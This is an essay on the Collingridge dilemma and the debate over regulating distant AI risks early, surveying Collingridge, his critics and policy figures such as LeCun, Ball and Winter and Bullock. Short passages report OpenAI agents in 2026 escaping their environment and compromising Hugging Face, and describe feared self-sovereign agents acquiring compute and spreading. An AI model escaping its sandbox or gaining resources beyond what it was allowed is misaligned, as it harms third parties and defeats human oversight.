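# The Collingridge Dilemma and Whether Distant AI Risks Justify Early Regulation

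## The Collingridge dilemma and Collingridge's remedy

The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easy to change while it is new, before people know what harm it will do, but slow and expensive to change once they know, because so much has come to depend on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar at Aston University in Birmingham, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Writers on nuclear power and nanotechnology have since used the idea, and both sides now cite it in the debate over whether governments should regulate dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) that may be decades away or wait until the technology has taken shape.

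Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have such effects and are able to change it. Early on, they can usually change the technology but don't know enough about its effects, and by the time they do, they have lost much of their ability to change it. The early difficulty is the information problem, because nobody can foresee a technology's effects until engineers have developed it and many people use it. The later difficulty is what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which habits, investment, dependent systems and interests build up around a technology. He summed up the dilemma by writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

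The philosopher Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, noted that Collingridge never wrote this out as a formal dilemma, and supplied one. A technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when change is expensive, difficult and slow. Control is impossible at the early stage and not feasible at the late stage, so it fails either way. The argument assumes that there is no stage in between. If there is a period when people know a fair amount and can still change a fair amount, the conclusion does not follow, and much of the later criticism targets this assumption.

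### The motor car, early and late

Collingridge illustrates the dilemma with the motor car in 1908. Manufacturers and governments could then have easily changed the car's design or the rules for its use. But on his account, they could not have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol, the drain on a non-renewable fuel, or the car's effects on social life.

British records from those years partly support Collingridge. People complained about cars mainly because of dust. *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905), in the trade paper Commercial Motor, printed a list of headings by an officer of the Automobile Club that gave dust as the chief cause of feeling against the motor car. In Parliament, Colonel Warde, a Kent member, asked about the danger to health and damage to property from dust, and the minister, John Burns, answered that he had passed such complaints to the Royal Commission on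 Motor Cars (Hansard, 1906). Cunnane's *Royal conclusions*, a look back over a century of transport law, lists among the commission's 24 proposals a 5 mph limit for certain heavy vehicles and a vehicle tax to pay for road improvements. So officials did respond to the harm that people could see, though it was minor compared with the harm cars later caused. Better roads reduce dust, but they also make room for more cars, a side effect that nobody could weigh at the time.

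A century later, the car illustrates the other half of the dilemma. ACOLA's *Locked into the car* (2018), a study from Australia's learned academies, traces the lock-in to mass adoption and to the roads, car parks and repair facilities built to serve it. Social norms and land use also shifted. Congestion and accidents are now well known, yet almost one in three new cars that Australians bought in 2013 was a sport utility vehicle. The estimate that small cars become more fuel-efficient each year does not cover these larger vehicles.

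Lead in petrol fits the pattern badly, though it appears on the list of things nobody could foresee in 1908, because there was a warning when refiners began adding it in the 1920s. Around the time the United States settled on leaded petrol, in 1925, Yale physiology professor Yandell Henderson told a conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease and that conditions would worsen too gradually for people to notice, according to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. The country adopted it anyway. The failure had less to do with missing information than with whose information counted. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, report Collingridge's view that one scientist, Kehoe, so dominated research on environmental lead in the 1930s that his findings set the wrong limit for safe exposure.

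### How entrenchment happens

A technology starts to become entrenched when other technologies come to depend on it. They adapt to it until changing it means changing all of them too. Anyone who wants to replace the petrol engine now has to deal with refineries, filling stations, mechanics' training and the layout of suburbs, none of which existed to serve it in 1908.

Genus and Stirling list the features that Collingridge took as signs that a technology would be hard to correct: large units, high capital cost, specialised infrastructure and a long lead time between the decision to build and a working plant. He found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. These features can bring economies of scale if the plan is right, but they make mistakes more expensive. The owners of a plant with a ten-year lead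 time have spent most of their money before they see the first evidence of a mistake, and if the plant is one enormous unit, they can do little except write it off.

Forecasts can then entrench a technology. Collingridge called this the hedging circle, and his main case was electricity. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they assume generous growth in demand and build large central power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more, so demand grows roughly as forecast, and the next forecasts start from there. Within the circle, building another large station always looks cautious and energy efficiency or small local generation looks like a gamble, even though nobody has tried these alternatives and found them inadequate.

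The people with a stake in a technology can also make it harder to control. As Parson (2016) points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people and firms, while its harms come late and are spread thinly over everybody. By the time regulators step in, the beneficiaries are organised, while those who bear the harms may not realise they have a stake. Collingridge added two obstacles. Competition between firms or countries can narrow the options, because rivals race to perfect the same design and stop looking at others. He also distrusted the experts, whom he thought too optimistic, too technical and too close to the large organisations that commission their work. He called the result dogmatism, and held that it thrives wherever outsiders cannot scrutinise decisions.

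### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge did not conclude from the dilemma that governments should regulate a technology early, before it becomes entrenched. He thought most attempts to escape the dilemma tried to improve prediction, typically by using Bayesian decision theory: listing the possible outcomes, assigning each a probability and a value, and choosing the option with the highest expected value. He considered this hopeless for a new technology because nobody can list all the possible outcomes. Such choices are decisions under ignorance, unlike what economists call decisions under risk, where the probabilities are known. He applied to decisions the philosopher Karl Popper's view of theories, that people can never prove them right and can only test them for errors and revise them. An early rule based on a forecast still depends on that forecast being right.

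So he worked on the late half of the dilemma instead, asking how people could choose technologies that can still be changed later. He identified four properties to look for.

Collingridge's central recommendation is that a decision should be correctable, or "corrigible". A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and correcting it costs little. The 5 mph limit of 1905 is an example. If it had proved too strict, hauliers would have said so within weeks, and Parliament could have changed the number. A decision to rebuild a city around the car meets none of these conditions.

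Controllability is a property of a whole system. Collingridge described a controller who adjusts a few variables to steer a system through an unpredictable environment. The system is easy to control if adjustments take effect quickly and mistakes are cheap to fix. He called the cost of fixing a mistake the control cost. When the control cost is unknown, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs. For example, suppose power station A costs 20 to build and 8 a year to run, while station B costs 100 to build and 3 a year to run. Over twenty years, A costs 180 in total and B costs 160, so B is cheaper if all goes well. But if the demand never arrives and the owner closes the station after two years, A will have cost 36 and B 106.

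Flexibility means keeping options open. The managers of an electricity supply have a range of options if it consists of many small units of several kinds, but very few if it depends on a few giant stations, each with its own special infrastructure. Collingridge warned that options also close by themselves as time passes.

A technology is insensitive to error when a wrong choice leads to nearly the same result as the right one, because people find the mistake soon and its cost would, in Collingridge's words, "make little difference to the final pay-off". For example, a road authority in 1906 choosing between two cheap dust treatments, each lasting a season, could have picked the worse one and lost little.

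Collingridge regarded these properties as different ways to achieve the same thing, and he acknowledged that they cost extra. In the power station example, A costs 20 more if demand does arrive.

Collingridge's later books widened his advice from choosing technologies to making policy. *Technology in the Policy Process* (1983) dealt with nuclear power and *The Management of Scale* (1992) with big projects generally, and both drew on the political scientist Charles Lindblom's incrementalism. Lindblom held that policy moves by small changes from its current position, though these may add up to a large change, and that the people affected keep adjusting to one another, which avoids the worst mistakes of central planning. Collingridge therefore advised against any decision that cannot be taken in small steps. He also wanted interest groups to share power over such decisions, each with a veto,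 and public argument about a technology to continue after its adoption, even if that meant reversing a deep commitment. Genus and Stirling read his approach as also counting against governments that pick a favoured technology and support it with subsidies and tax allowances.

These tests can apply to laws as well as machines. A statute is also a decision made under ignorance, and compliance departments and firms whose products happen to meet the standard come to depend on it. On Collingridge's terms, an early rule that legislators can easily revise may be better than no rule if something unalterable would otherwise be built in the meantime, but an early rule that nobody can revise may be as bad as a power station built too soon.

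### What the critics found

Croy's main objection concerns whether a more correctable option is worth its extra cost. In the example, station A costs 20 more if demand arrives and saves 70 if it does not, so A is the better choice only when the chance that demand does not arrive is above 20 in 90, or about 22 per cent. Collingridge holds that we cannot know that chance. Croy makes the same point with the car. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either, so the advice to take the most correctable path was useless at the stage it was meant for. He adds that urgency can justify a less flexible course, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

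Collingridge's answer, which Croy quotes at length, is that one can judge how controllable a system is from the system alone (its response time, its sunk cost), without knowing how its surroundings will affect it. That is true, but it does not meet the objection, because a buyer could learn which station is more controllable and still not know whether controllability is worth 20. Croy proposes a modest repair, which is that people should stop claiming that every technology must be correctable and make sure that some of the alternatives under development are. This requires only a rough idea of how bad the mistakes could be, which people have for most technologies.

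The gap in the formal argument matters here because knowledge comes by degrees. Croy notes that the car was new in 1908, but asks whether the electric car was new in 1990, when its effects were far easier to forecast. Collingridge gave no test for when a technology counts as new, and Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, likewise find him vague about what "early" and "late" mean.

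Parson examined the historical record, mostly of environmental and safety regulation over about forty years, and found that the dilemma is severe in some fields and slight in others. Where a technology is new but causes harm in a familiar way, regulators have managed well, though late. For example, any new engine burns fuel and gives off gases whose chemistry people already understand. In nuclear power and aviation, control is strong despite poor prediction, because there are few sites or standard designs, competent operators, and no serious political opposition to strict safety. Research on recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms) in the 1970s is a third kind of case, since public funders could hold the work back while experts assessed it.

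Collingridge thought nuclear power showed the dilemma at its worst, but Parson counts it a success. He gives zero projected radiation deaths among the public from the accident at Three Mile Island, and about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected ones from Chernobyl, against an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power in 2010 alone. He allows that a few decades may be too short a trial for rare disasters, and that waste disposal and the diversion of material to weapons remain unsolved. A defender of Collingridge could reply that he also objected to nuclear power's inflexibility, since money and years are sunk into plants that nobody can adjust, and that a good safety record does not answer this objection.

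Parson's examples of failed or nearly failed control are as useful as his successes. Control was slow and contentious when scientists discovered that something already in wide use did harm in a new way, as when chlorofluorocarbons turned out to destroy ozone. Control is also hard when the harm depends on how people respond to a product, as with smartphones, and hardest when a single name covers a shifting set of techniques. He lists AI among these weakly defined technologies. Debate under the one name tends to polarise, and a rule for the whole set is likely to catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones, or to draw a line that the next technical advance falls outside. On his account, then, AI rates poorly on both knowledge and control. He made this judgement in 2016, and the field has changed greatly since, but his reason does not depend on the state of the art.

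Another criticism, from Liebert and Schmidt, concerns power. In their reading, the dilemma assumes that technology moves in a line from science to product to market, that knowledge means facts and quantities about consequences, and that the people who act are mainly politicians steering the process from outside. They doubt all three assumptions. They argue that modern research has practical purposes from the start, so people can question those purposes long before there are consequences to measure, and that researchers themselves are among those who can change course. The history of leaded petrol partly supports them. Knowledge and power were intertwined from the first year, so a model in which society first learns and then acts misses most of what happened.

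Collingridge met an early version of this charge in 1985, when he replied to a critic who thought he had treated technology as separate from society. He answered that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. Genus and Stirling call the reply somewhat defensive, but they largely agree with him, since his work on experts and dogmatism is almost entirely about that side. Their own criticism is more practical. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but never explained how to identify them beforehand or how to give them influence over much stronger parties.

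Some people take the dilemma to mean that control always comes too early or too late, so there is no point in trying. Liebert and Schmidt note that it can feed this kind of pessimism, and even a belief that technology develops regardless of what people want. Parson's historical cases refute the extreme version, and Collingridge never held it; he posed the dilemma in order to find a way out of it. Genus and Stirling complain that researchers constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the arguments that follow it.

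Liebert and Schmidt worry more about the opposite fault, that anyone who applied the four criteria strictly might never develop a new technology. Small steps can also be too slow. Genus and Stirling accept that incrementalism is hard to reconcile with climate change, which seems to call for fast and broad transformation. Many small changes can add up, they say, but the tension remains. Trial and error works when people survive the errors and keep the power to correct them, a condition that matters a good deal for AI. If the first serious mistake could make correction impossible, "wait and correct" is no longer a correctable policy by Collingridge's own definition.

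### Dangers that may be decades away

In this debate, a timeline is the expected time until AI reaches a stated capability, such as doing most human work, and a long timeline is two decades or more. People with long timelines describe the risks that depend on such a capability as distant. These risks are a lasting loss of human control over systems more capable than their makers, and an economy that needs little human labour. Other forecasters expect them much sooner. Arguments for patience about the distant risks do not apply to cyberattacks using AI, which became a present danger in 2026.

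The dilemma gives people who expect AI's dangers to be distant arguments for both waiting and regulating early. The further off the danger, the less anyone knows about the systems that will pose it, but the longer AI has to become embedded in offices, power grids and armies before the evidence comes in. Parson, considering the same choice for emerging technologies in general, favored earlier intervention even under weak knowledge, provided that regulators could later tighten, loosen or redraw the controls. He admitted that this would give technical bodies more authority at some cost to democratic control.

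There are three main positions on regulating AI. The first is to let AI develop and deal with harms as they appear, mostly under existing law, because rules for systems that nobody has built will be wrong. Its defenders include Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who has written much about the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to move faster than law. The second is to build regulatory capacity now, including the staff, information, testing ability and legal authority a government needs to regulate well, but to wait for evidence before writing strict rules on what developers may build or release. The third is to pass binding rules long before the danger, perhaps with triggers that bring them into force only when AI reaches a measured capability, because by the time the evidence is clear, companies and their customers may be too entrenched for any legislature to move.

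## The case for waiting until AI takes shape

People who want governments to hold off on AI rules give three reasons. Some think human-level AI is too far away for anyone to make it safe now. Others think it may be close, but that nobody understands it well enough to write lasting rules. Still others argue from history that countries have done best when they let people try new technologies and dealt with the harms afterwards. Evidence that human-level AI is coming sooner would weaken only the first reason, so some people who expect it soon still want to wait.

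### Jet airliners in 1925

The best-known version of the argument from distance comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. He told the Financial Times that regulating the leading AI models would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet. Gizmodo reports that he also compared AI rules with governments hindering the early internet. In the interview text carried by Today in the Markets, he calls the debate on existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity) very premature until somebody has a design for a system that can learn as well as a cat. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* dates the interview to 19 October 2023.

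LeCun has used the comparison more than once. The Decision Management Community blog post *Yann LeCun* quotes a longer version, in which someone in 1925 calls for urgent work on controlling aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers over the oceans at close to the speed of sound. 21st Century Chronicle reports that he asked invited journalists how anyone in 1930 could have made a turbojet safe. He added that engineers later made jets extremely reliable and that the same would happen with AI.

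The argument for waiting is about engineering. A safety standard for a jet airliner covers things like the strength of a pressurised cabin, and nobody could have written one by studying the biplanes of 1925. A long timeline matters here only because it suggests that the design of advanced AI doesn't exist yet. LeCun accepts that AI will one day surpass human intelligence, but said in the Financial Times interview that several conceptual breakthroughs had to come first.

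But he does not seem to believe that all safety work must wait for the design. In the same interview he said that people could control very capable systems by building "moral character" into them, much as laws govern human behaviour. His talk to those journalists was about his own research on "objective-driven" AI, which aims to build systems that are safe and can plan and reason. So he thinks early safety research is useful, but he objects to early legislation.

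In May 2024 LeCun argued on X that it was too early to worry about AI as an existential risk and even more premature to regulate it, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Laughs As Meta's Chief AI Scientist*. Musk, founder of the rival company xAI, thought regulation would come regardless.

LeCun also argues that early rules would help the largest companies, which can afford to comply and which claim that only they can develop AI safely. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he called that claim "incredibly arrogant" and recommended open-source models, which anyone can download and build on. Meta was releasing such models itself, so it had an interest in the answer. The worry may still be right, but it is a reason to exempt small developers or to choose duties that are cheap to comply with. It doesn't depend on how distant the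 risks are, and would apply equally to rules passed in 2040.

The airliner comparison is not a reason to put off training inspectors. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the US Commerce Department responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents, 26 years before the first jet airliner, the British Comet, entered service. By then, governments had inspectors and accident investigators who had learned their trade on slower aircraft. After two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, investigators from British institutions that were already decades old traced the cause to metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin, a failure nobody could have written a rule against in 1925.

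Whether AI can learn as well as a cat also makes no difference to rules about cyberattacks by AI, which are already happening. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

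### Rules for a technology that nobody understands yet

Dean Ball has a different reason for wanting to wait. He was the main staff writer of the US government's AI Action Plan during five months at the White House, and then worked as an analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In September 2025 he told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was over 80 per cent, maybe 90, and that it might take only five to ten years. He defined superintelligence as something robustly better than humans at all cognitive work. He doubted that it would be godlike or take over overnight, because connecting AI to factories and weapons takes time.

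Ball objected that "regulation invites path dependency". Statutes, in other words, can become entrenched in the way Collingridge said technologies do. Wiblin summarised Ball's fear as locking in the wrong problem, tools and institutions, and Ball gave some detail on each in the interview.

Rogue AI might be the wrong problem to focus on. Ball thought it quite unlikely that a model would decide by itself to harm people. He worried more about concentrated power, for example if one AI company came to be worth $50 trillion. Open-source AI might help by letting more people build AI systems, so a law that discouraged it for safety's sake could make the imbalance worse. But Ball said open source might also turn out to be terrible, and he didn't claim to know.

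Ball's example of how early regulation could use the wrong tools was continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills after training. Engineers might achieve it by giving a model an enormous context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, and then the rules would need little change. Or they might find a way for the model to keep updating its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, in which case the model could change within days of inspectors approving it. Ball did not want the law to assume either outcome.

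He expected other interest groups to take over any central AI regulator. He named teachers' unions, actors and therapists, and pointed to laws in Nevada and Illinois that stop chatbots from providing mental health services. He argued that these groups would press even an office created to prevent catastrophes to protect jobs, leaving it less attention for its original purpose. He preferred private supervisory bodies that the government would charter and occasionally audit. These might work like bank supervisors, who can tell a bank that a practice breaks no rule but could lead to bigger problems, then check again in six months.

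Ball also holds public policy to a higher standard of proof than his own affairs. He said he would bet on his forecast in financial markets, but he would not want to impose policies on millions of people based on a vision of the future that he was 60 or 70 per cent confident in.

He allows exceptions where people understand the threat well. Experts have very good mathematical reasons to believe that quantum computers could break today's encryption, so governments were right to develop and standardise new encryption before such computers exist. He puts biosecurity and cybersecurity in the same class, though with a wider range of possible solutions. This exception is broad, because it lets a government prepare for a distant danger whenever the defence would be useful whatever form the danger takes.

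Ball's changing view of two California bills shows how he applies these ideas. The original version of SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, would have created a body to oversee the leading developers. Ball attacked the bill as an effort to strangle AI. Amendments partly won him over, and he came to see a plausible case for it, but he still moderately opposed it. He was less sure than its supporters about the exact nature of the risks and thought its liability provisions were premature. He also disliked its compute threshold, which selected models by the amount of computation used to train them (10^26 operations).

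About a month after those amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained with reinforcement learning (training by reward) to reason at length before answering. Ball concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematics, was well within sight. In 2025 he backed SB 53, a transparency law that does somewhat less than SB 1047, partly for this reason and partly because he and the people behind SB 1047 had come to understand each other better. He still disliked the compute threshold, which SB 53 kept. He thought the year's delay had done little harm, since no catastrophe had happened that SB 1047 would have prevented. That is true, but one year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

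Ball changed his mind because of a new capability, before anyone had been harmed. That is earlier than his general principle, that government should react, would suggest. Wiblin pressed him on that principle, arguing that legislators could pass rules a little early, see how they work and revise them each year, and that AI would never stand still long enough for a perfect moment to arrive. Ball answered that democratic governments are mostly reactive and probably should be. This doesn't fully answer Wiblin. A government that is slow to repair bad rules has a reason to wait, but it is usually also slow to pass good ones, which is a reason to start early.

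Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser make a related objection in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. They grant that early regulators often look in the wrong place. When steam trains were new, they say, officials worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding pressure vessels. But deciding not to act also shapes what comes next, much as letting pollution run its course does. Ball's own worry about a $50 trillion company is an example, because a company can grow that large without anybody passing a rule. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser add that legislators can revise their first attempt, although they concede that rules tend to persist even when evidence suggests changing them.

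Ball expects advanced AI to change how governments work, so he would rather see what institutions become possible before designing any to oversee it. This is the hardest part of his case to defend because, taken strictly, it means waiting until the AI that needs oversight has already arrived.

In *A Moving Target* (2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues from recent attempts to regulate AI. He published the essay the day after the United States Senate voted 99–1 to strike a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He compares early regulators with the British at Singapore, who had heavy guns ready for a naval attack from the south when the Japanese came from the north on bicycles. His main examples are the EU's AI Act, which its drafters repeatedly had to adjust as the technology changed, and SB 1047, whose thresholds he thinks would already have been poor at identifying the most capable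 models.

Leicht says the problem in both cases was that legislators targeted the way capable systems were being built at the time. In 2023 that meant using ever more computation to train a model before release. By 2025 developers were also using a great deal of computation while the model worked on a question, so a threshold based on training alone had become a worse measure of a system's capability. Leicht says that if the American government asked him for an ideal policy beyond the easy first steps, he could not give a strong answer, because he doesn't know whether the law should cover models, the products built on them, or the companies.

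He then asks whether anything could warn legislators that a paradigm has settled. Spending on chips is a poor guide because the same chips serve almost any method. Research is no better, since the public sometimes hears of a breakthrough only when a company puts it in a product. The effects on jobs, growth and safety are easier to observe, but a model might stay just short of transformative for many months until a small improvement makes it so. He writes that governments might learn only "once it's already too late" that a paradigm deserves attention.

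Leicht still sees a role for government. He opposed the moratorium because circumstances might require quick action, and he supports reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, outside testing and more state capacity. These measures make sense under any paradigm and help officials see which one they are in. He is doubtful about triggers, mainly because he thinks current tests are too easy to manipulate. He would change his mind on comprehensive regulation if there were a reliable way to recognise a lasting paradigm, or a conditional law that politicians wanted to pass. Policy experts would have to invent either one, so more years of AI progress will not end his wait on their own.

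### The record of light regulation

Adam Thierer made the historical argument at length in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. He also sees a benefit in the pacing problem, the gap between technology and law that most writers treat as a failure, because a product can reach people before officials can forbid it, and people can then learn from its use which fears were justified. He prefers courts, consumer protection law and "soft law" (guidelines and standards that officials can revise easily) to new statutes.

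Thierer and Collingridge both rely on trial and error, but Collingridge wanted it only for technologies that can be corrected. Thierer's default applies to any technology until someone makes the case against it, so it works best when the harms are small, visible and reversible.

Pethokoukis and Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI*, apply similar reasoning to AI. Bronwyn Howell, an economist of regulation at the American Enterprise Institute, cites the old requirement that a man with a flag walk in front of a car. She says that lawmakers had runaway horses in mind, although cars were easier to control than horses, and that pedestrians learned to watch for the flag instead of the car. Britain's version dated from 1865, and Parliament stopped requiring a walking attendant for light motor vehicles in 1896. Legislators can therefore undo a bad early rule, but it may take thirty years.

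Howell also argues that the regulation of medicines is a poor model for AI law. A drug company knows who will take its product and can test it for specific harms, whereas an open-source developer can't know who will build on a model or for what purpose. If officials don't know which harm they are guarding against, she says, they may block something useful and give the public a false sense of security.

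She cited a Stanford count of 123 incidents in 2023 as evidence that AI was doing little harm, since that number is tiny compared with how often people used AI. The low count is reassuring about everyday harms such as bad advice, but it is little help in judging the risk of a rare event that might do enormous damage, because such an event would not appear in the count until it happened.

She adds that developers have no interest in releasing something harmful, but this argument looks weaker now. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Curi and her colleagues describe AI executives who believe they are in a race that they cannot safely slow on their own. A firm may want a safe product and still release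 early if it expects a rival to do so.

The internet is the favourite example of people who share Thierer's view, but Howell doubts that it fits. When James Pethokoukis asked her whether the light regulation of the 1990s was a quirk of history, she suggested that people trusted the internet because it came out of a national security project, where engineers had already tested it in a controlled setting. AI models have had no such trial period, which she thinks may help explain why the public wants more precaution.

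### When the waiting would end

LeCun's condition for ending the wait is the clearest, because it is a specific event. But there is no agreed test for whether an AI learns as well as a cat, and the people who would have to judge the result disagree about how close AI is. His condition also leaves time to act only if a long gap separates the design from its widespread use. For the jet engine, 22 years passed between Frank Whittle's turbojet patent filing in 1930 and the Comet's first paying passengers in 1952, but a software company can release a new model to millions of people within days of deciding to do so.

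Ball has given no date or threshold, but the events of 2026 have clearly changed his position. He took a job at OpenAI in June (Page, 2026). That month he was still worried about the cost of holding models back. Willison (2026) quotes an essay in which Ball says that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in its first few months on the market, so each week of delay hurts them. Ball adds that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve the hundred or so companies the government might allow to use a model.

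By September he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and Curi and colleagues quote him as writing that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". He described with alarm "self-sovereign" agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, like autonomous corporations. A year earlier, in 2025, he had found much the same picture fairly reassuring, saying that an AI seeking power would probably behave like a business and create a great deal of economic value.

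According to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026), he also wrote that human experts could no longer guarantee, or soon would be unable to guarantee, that frontier systems would not do dangerous and unpredictable things. He called for an end to the "race" in AI development and for international coordination. He asked whether he should envy another country for being faster to build machines that it could not control either. That same week Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, rejected a pause, arguing that China would not pause. His reason does not depend on how distant the risks are or how little is known about them, so better evidence about the risks might not change his mind.

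Readers may discount Ball's new warnings because he now works for a company with a stake in the outcome. When OpenAI and others called for restraint, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. But the warnings conflict with the commercial case Ball had made for quick releases only three months earlier. They also offer less guidance on law than they may seem to, because believing that loss of control is a near-term danger does not settle what a binding rule should contain. In Exame's account, Ball wanted governments to help with diplomacy and with work on alignment, security and monitoring. By Wiblin's account, he already preferred in 2025 to regulate companies instead of models selected by compute thresholds, but he also said then that it was too early for big, ambitious steps.

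## The case for building public capacity before writing strict rules

In 2025 Dean Ball thought that superintelligence might be only five to ten years away and that it was still too early for ambitious laws. Others who hold both views want governments to use the time to build regulatory capacity, which they can do without yet deciding to regulate.

People with very different timelines for AI have supported this position. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, legal scholars at the Institute for Law & AI, don't know when AI will transform society but think it could happen within ten years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect it to take decades. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects extremely capable AI within a year or two. He supported preparation before strict rules but now thinks that stage is over.

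### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the fullest version of the argument. It rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop transformative AI within ten years. They define this as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should handle them.
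3. A technology with such large effects, and with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they can't wait until the systems exist.

They don't defend the first assumption, which they say others have debated at length. The third assumption is their answer to Thierer. They share much of his distrust of regulators and blame overregulation of nuclear power for hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. But nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. They argue that if AI comes to matter as much to armies as nuclear fission did, governments will regulate it, and an unprepared government is likely to regulate it harshly or badly.

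The second assumption is their reason for not writing detailed rules now. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress tried to get ahead of home taping, but the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. Like Ball, they worry about path dependency. In the interview *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed a further risk in Europe's precautionary approach, that officials will lack the expertise to enforce the rules they have written.

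So Winter and Bullock recommend measures that would improve almost any later decision and cost companies very little. Their argument in effect depends on a fifth assumption, that such measures exist, and they defend it measure by measure.

| Measure | What governments would gain | Cost that Winter and Bullock concede |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies publish safety policies and report tests and incidents to an agency | Information, and practice in handling it securely | Publication can expose trade secrets, and heavy reporting duties could slow companies down |
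| Independent audits, once reporting works | A check on whether companies follow their own policies | More work for companies than disclosure |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Warnings from inside the companies | Some frivolous lawsuits |
| A properly funded testing agency | First-hand knowledge of what models can do | Public money |
| Security standards for model weights | A chance to act before spies or criminals have the model | Little, because the standards would be voluntary |
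| Faster hiring and better pay | Experts in post before an emergency | Public money |
| Legal definitions that agencies can update | Rules that keep up with the technology | Less democratic control |
| No sweeping federal ban on state AI laws | States can act while Congress does not | A possible patchwork of state rules |

Winter and Bullock think reporting would be a very light burden. A rule that the Biden administration proposed and later officials abandoned would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. None of the companies objected to the basic idea. Whistleblower protection matters because a dangerous release may be legal. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a model like it without warning.

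To show the problem with fixed definitions, advocates of building capacity first point to the version of SB 1047 that California's governor vetoed in 2024, which would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base version had apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the model's full cost was closer to the threshold than it suggests, but the legislature would have needed a new bill to change the threshold.

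The proposal is "radical" because of its budget. Winter and Bullock say governments should be willing to devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to these measures. They write that even if a measure had a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing, the other 5 per cent would justify its cost a thousand times over. For a programme costing $1 billion, success would then have to be worth $20 trillion. This is conceivable if success means avoiding a catastrophe, but a better-staffed agency would usually make a smaller difference than that. At the same odds, the programme would break even if success were worth $20 billion, which is much easier to believe. So the argument supports spending far more than governments do now, but not an almost unlimited amount, because each extra billion achieves less than the last.

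Money may not be the main constraint. Winter and Bullock themselves point out that Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023, and that AI companies can pay experts many times a government salary. If legislators use their one chance to pass an AI bill on protecting whistleblowers, they can't use it on something else.

Winter and Bullock answer four objections, one of which is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that powers to collect information and hire people are not easily abused. This is true of most of their proposals, but less true of the flexible rules they also favour, including triggers, because a trigger can lead to a binding limit.

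Another objection is that flexible agencies are less accountable to voters than legislatures are. Those who favor building capacity first acknowledge this trade-off, but think an unprepared government might do something much less democratic, such as taking over AI development in secret. They left broader emergency powers off their list because they worry about government abuse. They say the Department of War had appeared to misuse such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation.

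The last objection is that private supervisory bodies, like those Ball prefers, could do the job. Advocates of building public capacity first like the idea, but government would still have to license those bodies and deal with a company that refused to cooperate, so Ball's plan needs public capacity too.

### If transformative AI is thirty years away

Winter and Bullock accept that their measures would be mostly redundant if progress levelled off and transformative AI were clearly not coming. In a shorter magazine version, Bullock (2026) extended the period from ten years to "15 years or so" and wrote that even a small chance of such systems should persuade people. Neither text deals directly with the view that transformative AI is thirty years away.

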